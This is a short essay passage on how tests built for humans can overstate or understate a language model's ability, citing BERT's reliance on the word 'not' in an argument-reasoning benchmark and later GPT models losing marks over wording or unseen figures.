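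Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which a test did overstate a machine's ability. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance on a test that asks which of two statements fits an argument. One argument was that people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, since someone who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose that right for life. BERT had to choose between the statements that car theft is a serious crime and that it isn't. Researchers later found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they removed this pattern from the test, BERT did no better than guessing. People who took the original test had probably never noticed the pattern, so it hadn't made the test a worse measure of human reasoning.

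Tests for humans can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-5.2 lost nearly all its marks on one relativity question because of the word "comoving", and GPT-3.5 couldn't see the figures that most FCI questions refer to. A fair examiner would correct for scores that are too low or too high, whether the test-taker is a model or a person. Blind students get descriptions of the figures, and an examiner would probably ask how a student had prepared if she scored 97 on conceptual questions but 50 on applying the same concepts.
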